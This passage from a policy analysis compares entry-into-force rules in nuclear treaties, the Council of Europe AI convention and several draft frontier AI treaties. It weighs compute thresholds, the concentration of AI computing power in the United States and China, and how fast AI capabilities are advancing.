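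The NPT has constrained far more, since it binds most states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and gives international inspectors a role in checking. But entry into force has not guaranteed compliance or continued membership. North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested nuclear weapons. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. The nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament but have achieved less than many parties want. allAfrica reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus.

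The test ban, by contrast, has probably influenced what states do, even though it is not in force. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the decades before it and around a dozen in the thirty years since, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*. The later tests were by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea from 2006 to 2017 (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). None of the three has signed the treaty.

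The treaty is only partly responsible for this decline. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the treaty opened for signature. The end of the Cold War and the nuclear powers' existing test data also made restraint easier. But the treaty gave governments a common standard, and it set up a commission that began building a worldwide monitoring network before entry into force. The CTBTO counts 307 certified facilities in that network, which makes tests harder to hide.

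Signatories' legal obligations before the treaty enters into force are less clear. Most experts think that article 18 of the Vienna Convention already prohibits them from testing, because a test would defeat the treaty's purpose, but Carlson (2019) notes that not everyone accepts this. The 2025 joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that voluntary pauses in testing lack the permanent, legally binding effect that entry into force would have.

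The restraint is now under strain. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Data from the treaty's monitoring system and other seismic networks are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

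In that speech, the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that the delay prevents short-notice inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, although the monitoring network can operate provisionally. Seismic stations may be unable to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical explosion or an earthquake, and inspectors on the ground could help settle a dispute over which it was.

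A lower threshold would have solved only part of this problem. If the treaty had required sixty ratifications, it would have entered into force long ago and its parties could have inspected one another. But China, which has not ratified it, would have had no duty under the treaty to let inspectors into Lop Nur.

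## The Council of Europe AI convention and its threshold of five

The first binding international treaty on AI needs only five ratifications to enter into force, less than half as many as the Montreal Protocol needed. It has received one in the more than two years since it opened for signature, which suggests that high thresholds are not the main reason agreements stall.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations, but China did not. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

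### What the convention requires

The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The official text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that put principles including transparency, accountability, equality and privacy into practice. People must also be able to contest decisions that rely on AI and complain to an authority. The words "or maintain" let a party rely on laws it already has. Guidance and other non-binding measures can also count, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

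Article 16 is the convention's closest equivalent to the assessments in the 2013 amendment. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it judges unacceptable.

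The convention does not require developers to get a government permit to train or release a frontier model, nor does it require authorities to refuse applications when the risks are too uncertain. The text does not mention training compute or set special rules for the most capable models.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the work of building a frontier model would therefore fall outside it. Once released, the model would in principle have to comply, including in its design and development. But the convention does not define "made available", so it is unclear whether it covers a model that a company runs only for its own staff. The 2013 amendment, by contrast, requires a full assessment of research.

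The convention's principles apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including the leading frontier developers, a party must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

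A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law. The convention excludes national defence altogether. If a company sold the same model to banks and to an intelligence service, the convention would still cover the banks' use.

Enforcement is weaker under the AI convention than under the London Protocol, where a party can generally take a dispute to arbitration. Parties to the convention would report within two years of joining on what they had done, and a conference of the parties could make recommendations. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Each party would also have to set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, which may be the most demanding duty for a small state.

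### One ratification, and which states can supply the rest

Article 30 requires five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, to ratify the convention before it can enter into force. Once they have, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed 21 signatories and only the EU's ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the three-month wait would have delayed entry into force until 1 February 2027, so the convention is not in force in December 2026.

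Some websites report otherwise. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention had passed its threshold and would enter into force that November. The update names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The Dutch database lists no ratification by any of them, and France has not signed the convention.

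The EU's ratification counts towards the total of five, because article 30 refers to "signatories" and lets the EU sign. It does not count towards the minimum of three member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

| Group | Size | Signed | Ratified | Counts towards the minimum of three? |
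|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| EU member states | 27 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but the EU joins in their place |
| The EU itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Non-member states that took part in the negotiations | 11 | 5 | 0 | No |

All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, so they could easily have supplied the three ratifications. But the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) concludes that "only the Union should become a party", on the grounds that the convention overlaps so much with the EU's AI Act and other EU law that member states no longer have the power to join it themselves.

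Three ratifications must therefore come from the other 19 members. The number of states that could bring the treaty into force shrank without any change to its text, as happened with Kyoto after the American withdrawal. The effect is milder here because no single state has a veto and 15 of the 19 have already signed.

Under the decision, if the EU fails to get the 27 votes it wants in the conference of the parties, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. This fallback cannot help the convention reach its threshold, because the parties will settle the voting rules after the convention enters into force.

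### Why ratification has been slow

The EU took twenty months to ratify the convention after signing it, although it needed no new AI legislation. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, nine months after the EU signed. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the Commission's argument that the AI Act already covers most of what the convention requires. The European Parliament consented another nine months later, in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of the EU approved the convention in April, and the EU ratified it in May. Given the wide margin in Parliament, most of the delay seems to have come from the procedure itself.

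Switzerland shows how domestic legislation can slow a willing government. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and signed it the following month. It had earlier planned to put a bill out for public consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* page. By October 2026 the date had moved to spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. The bill will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Parliament must still pass it after the consultation, so Switzerland probably cannot ratify before 2028.

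The British delay is harder to attribute to legislation. The United Kingdom signed on the first day. When Lord Clement-Jones asked in February 2026 when it would ratify, the minister, Lord Leong, spoke generally about international cooperation and gave no date (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). When a peer asked again in June, the minister replied that the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left states broad discretion over implementation, but again gave no date (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

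If the minister is right, the United Kingdom could ratify with little or no new law. However, the peer also quoted an earlier government statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification, which suggests some work remains. The government does not appear to be in a hurry. Low priority also seemed to explain much of the delay over the 2013 amendment, which would have required more of governments.

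The United States also signed on the first day, under President Joe Biden. It has since become less interested in international regulation of AI, as another peer remarked in the June debate. But it cannot block the convention, because it is not a Council of Europe member and the threshold can be met without it. Its changed position could matter only indirectly, for example if allies saw less point in ratifying a treaty that the leading AI power was likely to stay out of.

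The signatures show little sign of that. Ten of the 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan and Switzerland, signed after President Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Signing commits a government to much less than ratifying, though, so an effect on ratification remains possible.

### Whether a low threshold has helped

By October 2026, the convention had too few ratifications for any lower threshold to have brought it into force in a useful way. Even a threshold of one would have bound only the EU, which would have had no other party to owe obligations to. Lowering the threshold would not have produced more ratifications.

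The 2013 amendment is the opposite case. A threshold of five would have brought it into force in April 2019, sixty days after Estonia's acceptance. The lower threshold would have mattered there because some governments had already completed their domestic procedures.

It is too early to call the AI convention stalled. It was adopted about two and a half years ago. At that age, the 2013 amendment had no acceptances, while the High Seas Treaty had already passed sixty ratifications, twelve times as many as the AI convention needs. The number of ratifications required does not determine how fast governments ratify.

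The Council of Europe's own treaties also often start slowly. Its 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same threshold, five ratifications including three by member states, and entered into force two years and seven months after it opened for signature. It now has more than seventy parties. The Council's 1981 convention on personal data also needed five ratifications, and took more than four and a half years to enter into force. To enter into force as quickly as the cybercrime convention, the AI convention would need its four remaining ratifications by the end of December 2026, which looks very unlikely.

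### What five ratifications would achieve

The EU, Iceland, Norway, San Marino and Uruguay could bring the convention into force together, but this would change little for frontier AI. The EU will implement the convention through the AI Act and other EU law, which already apply to American and Chinese companies that sell AI systems in Europe. The governments of the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, would have no new duty to control what those companies do at home.

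American ratification might not change much either. The United States could rely on voluntary measures for private companies and on the exclusions for research, national security and defence, so its companies could probably go on training frontier models much as they do now. A higher threshold or a list of required states would not change this, because the limit is in the convention's content.

Entry into force would still have some practical value. Parties would have to exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that arise in private companies and in research. The research exclusion does not remove this duty. The EU would also be obliged to the other parties to follow the convention's principles even if it weakened the AI Act, although any party can withdraw by giving notice.

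A state that took no part in negotiating the convention, such as China, cannot sign it. Under article 31, the Council of Europe can invite such a state to join only after the convention enters into force, and only if all existing parties agree. The first few states to ratify would therefore each be able to veto invitations to such states.

A threshold of five suits this convention because much of its benefit goes to people in each party's own territory. Norway can give its residents a way to contest an automated decision whether or not Japan does too, and Norwegian companies lose little as a result. By contrast, a government that made its developers wait for permits would have more reason to care whether rival countries did the same.

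Adding permits to the convention later would be difficult. Under article 28, an amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it, which is stricter than the London Protocol's two-thirds rule. Each new party would add a possible veto. The preamble does allow for "further instruments" on specific issues, so governments that wanted permits for frontier models could write a separate protocol with its own threshold.

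## Entry-into-force rules in draft frontier AI treaties

No existing treaty requires permits for frontier AI development. Eight of the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but this did not commit any of them to a duty aimed at general-purpose models. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, but have written far more about what states should restrict than about how those agreements would enter into force.

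Of four papers on AI treaties, only Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets a threshold for entry into force. It contains a complete treaty of fourteen articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a complete treaty of fifteen. MIRI wants to stop the development of AI that far surpasses humans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends provisions for a treaty. Finke examines how the parties to such a treaty could later relax its limits.

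All four proposals restrict AI through training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More operations tend to produce a more capable model, and regulators can measure them more easily than capability. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft. The two bans in the table begin at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth as many.

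| Text | Entry into force | Trigger for duties | Who assesses | Who gives permission | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 London amendment | Two-thirds of the parties | A listed activity, ocean fertilization | National authority | National authority | No duties |
| Miotti | Two ratifications | Safeguards above 10²¹ operations, ban above 10²⁴ | Each state, under its own rules | Each state, below the ban | No specific clause |
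| Scher and colleagues | No rule | Approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | International technical body and inspectors | American and Chinese inspectors | No access to AI chips; sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No rule | An amount that AI safety institutes would set | AI safety institutes and accredited auditors | No permit to start, but states must pause dangerous projects | No specific provision |
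| Finke | No rule | A cap at an unspecified level | A new body proposes when to raise the cap | Not specified | Pressure to join |

### A treaty that any two states could start

Under article XIII of Miotti's draft, the treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. States can sign it until then and can also accede. A state that joins later is bound 30 days after it deposits its instrument with the UN Secretary-General. Any party may withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

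The threshold counts only instruments of "ratification", although the same article lets signatories accept or approve the treaty instead. On a strict reading, an acceptance would not count towards the two required. This is probably a drafting slip.

Miotti gives no reason for choosing a threshold of two, but the number suits the aim of quickly ending a race between AI developers. If the United States and China ratified on the same day, the treaty would bind both two months later, and no other government could delay it.

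However, the article allows the treaty to enter into force without those two states. Iceland and Palau could bring it into force, although neither is home to a frontier developer. Article II would then oblige them to prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. People in both countries would lose access to most leading AI models, while American and Chinese companies went on building them and selling them elsewhere.

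A threshold is supposed to spare early joiners this kind of burden, but a threshold of two hardly does. Small states would therefore probably wait for large ones to join, in which case the low threshold would have no benefit. This seems a more serious objection than the risk of a false start, since a treaty between two small states would do little harm to anyone else.

Entry into force without the United States and China could still cause some trouble. The first parties would meet after a year to review the level of the ban and would have to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. If the United States and China joined later, they would have to accept what the first parties had begun or insist on reopening it.

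The low number is less of a problem for the two large states, because neither has to go first. They can agree to deposit their instruments of ratification on the same day, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A draft with no final clauses

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no article on signature, ratification, accession or entry into force, yet three of its articles depend on the date it enters into force. Article II separates existing models from new ones by that date, article V gives parties 120 days from it to bring their AI chips under monitoring, and article XIV requires a review conference three years after it.

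The Vienna Convention's default rule, consent by every negotiating state, would fill part of the gap. If only the United States and China negotiated the agreement, the rule would have the same effect as a threshold requiring consent from those two named states. MIRI seems to have this in mind, since its summary describes a bilateral agreement that other nations join later. But if thirty governments negotiated the text, any one of them could block its entry into force. The treaty would also need a rule for later members, because under article 15 of the Convention a state can accede only if the treaty allows it or the states concerned have otherwise agreed.

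The missing rule matters because the plan relies on precise timing. On the first day, inspectors would begin monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. By the tenth day, they would cover every cluster above 1,000 H100s. Governments could prepare only if they knew the starting date well in advance. Under a rule like the London Protocol's, that date would depend on when the last government needed to meet the threshold finished its domestic procedure.

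A long wait would also give states time to hide chips. Developers could use the wait to finish large training runs, because the draft lets people keep using models that exist when it enters into force and limits only their further training.

The draft puts an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, with the United States and China as founding members. Scher and colleagues justify this by the two countries' lead in AI. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to join, but keep the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly.

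An amendment takes effect for every party once the council members agree on it. Other parties can recommend changes, but their acceptance is not required. This would prevent the kind of delay that has held up the 2013 amendment, which 38 governments must accept. However, by joining, France or India would accept in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed. This is the best objection to the design, since the agreement needs many other members to work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states will join only if it serves their security and economic interests, and they leave open who else might sit on the council.

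MIRI researchers also helped produce a version with a broader council, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, for the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives each party one vote in a general conference and sets up a fifteen-member council, which has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and takes most decisions by majority. The drafters, who say they are not well-versed in international law, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have floundered from the start without those five powers as central partners. But France and China did not join that treaty until 1992.

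Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the proposal again in July 2026 and still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

### Proposals that assume who will join

Scholefield and colleagues write that their treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective. They offer a list of provisions rather than a finished text, so they do not make this a condition for entry into force. If drafters added that condition, the treaty would name both countries and could not enter into force until both had ratified it.

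Scholefield and colleagues call their treaty "conditional" because developers could continue unless tests showed an unacceptable risk. It would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in several countries. They chose the institutes partly because this arrangement already works on a small scale. The American and British institutes, for example, have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

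The proposal's weak point is that nothing in its list of provisions would settle a disagreement between the institutes, for example if the American institute cleared a model that its Chinese counterparts considered dangerous. Secrecy may prevent an institute from running the most thorough tests on models from other countries, so it would have to trust the results of the institutes there. China had no official national institute when the proposal appeared in 2025, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Governments would also have to ratify the treaty without knowing how many models it would cover, because the institutes would set the trigger.

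Finke assumes that all NATO members and China sign, while some states with a smaller but real capacity to build frontier AI stay out. Finke uses this scenario to study how the agreement might end and does not propose it as an entry-into-force threshold. If it were one, more than thirty states would have to join, many without a frontier developer, and any of them could block the treaty.

In Finke's plan, the limits last five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing them, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties must then agree to the conditions. If they cannot, they may agree to extend the limits by two years or end them. Finke gives the decision to the parties because an organisation acting alone might set conditions that were too lax or too strict.

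However, a single party could refuse both the conditions and an extension, and wait for the five years to run out. The restrictions would then end through inaction, whereas inaction keeps the London amendment from entering into force. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen subset of the parties could be enough. The drafters would then have to decide whose consent is essential, much as they do when setting a named-state threshold.

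### A list of activities or an amount of computing

The London amendment lists one activity, ocean fertilization, and whether a project counts depends on its purpose. The AI drafts mostly use a computing threshold instead, which a regulator can apply without judging why a company is training a model. Miotti's draft also bans human-level AI, however much computing it takes.

Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier drafts set compute triggers anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A trigger at the low end would cover developers far beyond the leading companies. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in a week. At that speed, they would pass Miotti's lower trigger in less than a day. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab. Miotti's safeguards could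 therefore apply to a great many projects.

A numerical trigger can also have gaps, as the London amendment does for pipelines on the shore. Miotti's draft defines an operation as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most training in less precise number formats, so a company could argue that its training run did not count. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

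The larger difficulty is that the right number changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years:

3^4.2 ≈ 100

A developer could then train it without reporting it to anyone, unless the treaty's parties had lowered the reporting threshold. The parties to the London Protocol have spent about as long discussing which techniques to add to their list. Scher and colleagues try to slow the change by also restricting research into more efficient training methods.

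Their draft lets the head of its technical body change the trigger immediately when waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Miotti's draft provides for a yearly conference to review the level of the ban, and for the future agency to adjust it, but it has no voting rule for the conference and no article on amendments. Until the agency exists, a party that dislikes a new limit could argue that it never consented to it, and different parties might end up with different limits.

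### Who assesses the risk and who gives permission

The London amendment bars permits when there isn't enough information about likely effects. Applied to AI, that rule could block every frontier training run because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

They respond by banning the largest training runs, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology, and by checking how developers carry out smaller ones. Before a run above 10²² operations, the government concerned must report it to the technical body and give supervised access to all training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved techniques, and the run can start only if both give written approval. The technical body can examine the model during training and order a pause if it finds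 worrying capabilities.

Under the AI draft, an American and a Chinese official could each veto a German company's work in Germany. Under the London amendment, Germany would decide on an iron experiment itself, even if another country objected. The AI draft also sets few limits on the inspectors' discretion, and any complaint from the German government would go to the council on which the United States and China sit. Either country could use its veto to hold back a foreign competitor.

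Miotti stays closer to the London model and leaves these decisions to each government. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations, developers must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The draft has no common test like the London criteria for legitimate research, so one party could demand much more than another. Parties promise only to negotiate on letting in independent evaluators, so international checks would come later.

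Scholefield and colleagues would let training begin and have the model tested during development. The tests would need access to the model's inner workings, and the institutes could require a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that the risks are below a set level. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to ensure that development stops. The London amendment, by contrast, requires the assessment before the activity begins.

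This approach depends on tests that are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be "convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but they also quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Strict and lenient institutes could therefore reach very different decisions, as national authorities could under the London amendment.

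Relying on national authorities also assumes that governments have some capacity in this field. For example, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no rules within its scope in South Africa, whose government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

The London amendment and the MIRI draft treat research in nearly opposite ways. The amendment permits ocean fertilization only as research. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable, but would let companies keep selling access to existing models. Both aim to stop the step their drafters consider most dangerous, which is large-scale use in the case of ocean fertilization and the creation of a more powerful system in the case of AI.

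### States that stay outside

Like the London Protocol, Miotti's draft can be evaded through states that do not join. Parties must prohibit the transfer of AI systems above the ban's threshold, which would cover exports of finished models, but the draft has no rule against selling chips to non-parties. A developer could move to a country outside the treaty and still buy chips from a member country.

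Scholefield and colleagues include no penalty for non-parties in their own list of provisions, though they consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining. They describe a plan by Trager and colleagues under which an international body would certify that states meet common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones to keep their certificates.

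The concern about outsiders also affects how easily parties can leave. Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a non-party obtained enough chips to catch up, the parties could withdraw before it finished building. Finke would include no right to withdraw if every capable state joined. Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves. They require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

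The draft by Scher and colleagues is also by far the strictest towards states that never join. Only parties may own large clusters of AI chips, and parties would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. Scher and colleagues argue that states would do this anyway if they felt threatened enough, and that stating the rules openly makes it less likely they will have to.

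The obvious danger is war. Parties would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but the promise would not bind the state under attack, which might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but it is doubtful whether that right covers a strike on a data centre before any armed attack has begun.

Denying chips to outsiders is less dangerous, but it needs more members than the United States and China, the two that would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to produce them. They suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the Netherlands could join as a party. If the agreement entered into force with only the United States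 and China, it would not yet oblige Taiwan or the Netherlands to refuse a sale.

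## How frontier AI politics differs from marine geoengineering

The London amendment has stalled mostly because dozens of governments have had little reason to act on it, whereas an AI treaty with permits would be more likely to stall because one or two governments had strong reasons to refuse it. Five differences between the two subjects affect what an entry-into-force threshold has to achieve.

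| Difference | Marine geoengineering | Frontier AI | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A company can work from almost any port | The United States and China have about four-fifths of AI computing capacity | Particular states matter more than the number of states |
| Stakes | A small industry with no obvious military use | Very large commercial and military value | Governments will decide deliberately, so consent could come quickly or not at all |
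| Rivalry | A hold-out state gains little from others' restraint | A hold-out state might overtake those that stop | Rivals will want the treaty to bind them on the same day |
| Pace | Techniques change over years | Capabilities change over months | A long wait costs more |
| Verification | A release at sea is easy to miss | Data centres are visible, but their use is not | States with chips and data centres must take part, and must accept intrusive checks |

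### Who has the computing power and the leading models

A company can fertilize the ocean with a ship and some iron, but to train a frontier model it needs a data centre full of specialised chips, most of which are in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China.

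Counting by owner gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, but this figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Smuggling may have supplied about a third of China's total, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

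The American lead in AI models is shorter than the lead in chips suggests. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index found that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can still take months to close. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, also put the Chinese lag at several months or more.

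These shares make a weighted threshold awkward. Suppose a treaty required consent from states with 55 per cent of AI computing power, the share that Kyoto and Paris used for emissions. The United States could meet that condition alone, and the rest of the world could not meet it without the United States:

100 − 72 = 28

China's consent would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90 per cent. Any other group of states with a tenth of the world's capacity could then block the treaty too. Drafters who thought both countries essential could more simply require both to ratify by name, although each would then have a veto.

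A threshold based on the number of ratifying states would suit a frontier AI treaty even less than it suits marine geoengineering. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so a two-thirds rule would make the treaty's entry into force depend on states whose consent adds little to its coverage. Using Epoch's data on notable models, Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models.

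Access to AI is much less concentrated than the training of frontier models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by only four months on average. A treaty on training frontier models could start with very few states, but a treaty on using powerful models would therefore need many more.

### Commercial and military value

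Planktos could not raise the money for its iron project, whereas private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk's report on the Stanford index. Any government that limited AI training would be restricting one of its most valuable industries.

It might also be restricting its armed forces. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. Chan also argued that Chinese policymakers are less interested in matching human intelligence than in using AI across manufacturing, health care and other sectors. If so, a limit on only the most capable models might burden China less than its rivalry with the United States suggests, but China may still want those models for its military.

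In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

The London amendment stalled partly because it was a low priority for governments. The stakes are higher for AI, and the governments that matter most do not treat it as a low priority. Leaders who wanted an AI agreement could push it through quickly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but opponents would fight it, as the United States and Saudi Arabia fought mandatory carbon pricing for ships.

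Whether the stakes of AI make a treaty easier or harder to reach depends largely on how dangerous governments believe AI is. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, which gave an international body unprecedented control, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Finke's plan for an AI agreement assumes that signatories would consider AI comparably dangerous. The American government did not hold that view in November 2026.

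### What a hold-out state could gain

If Germany forbids commercial ocean fertilization and another country does not, the other country's companies may sell carbon credits that German companies cannot, but Germany is no less secure. By contrast, a state that kept developing AI while others stopped might gain an economic and military advantage over them. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

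If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept up their pace, China would catch up in about seven months. Even the Paris Agreement, the fastest of the seven treaties compared earlier, took eleven months to enter into force. An American government would therefore be very reluctant to apply the limits early and wait for China to ratify.

Stopping unilaterally may also achieve little. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

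The United States is trying to hold China back without a treaty. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

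If these controls work, Washington has less reason to accept limits on its own companies. Beijing has reason to fear that a freeze would make the American lead permanent. Each side may think it can get better terms later, the Americans because their lead in chips could grow and the Chinese because they expect to build their own chips. A high threshold would protect whichever side ratified first but would not give the other side a reason to follow.

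### What a wait would cost

Ocean fertilization has changed little since 2013, so delaying the amendment has done limited damage to the rule it contains. AI capabilities change much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

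The number of doublings while a treaty is waiting to enter into force is the wait divided by the doubling time. The table uses waits of eleven months, as for the Paris Agreement, and three years. The last column shows the number of doublings if progress slowed to one every seven months.

| Wait | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 3.1 doublings, about 8 times longer | 1.6 doublings, about 3 times longer |
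| 3 years | 10 doublings, about 1,000 times longer | 5.1 doublings, about 35 times longer |

According to METR, the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Eight times that is more than five working weeks, and a thousand times is about thirteen working years, at 2,000 hours a year.

These figures assume that the trend continues for the whole wait, which it may not. Nobody has tested models on tasks that take a person thirteen years, and a time horizon a thousand times longer would not make a model a thousand times more dangerous. But even on the slower trend, if a treaty took three years to enter into force, the models in use by then would be very different from those its drafters had in mind.

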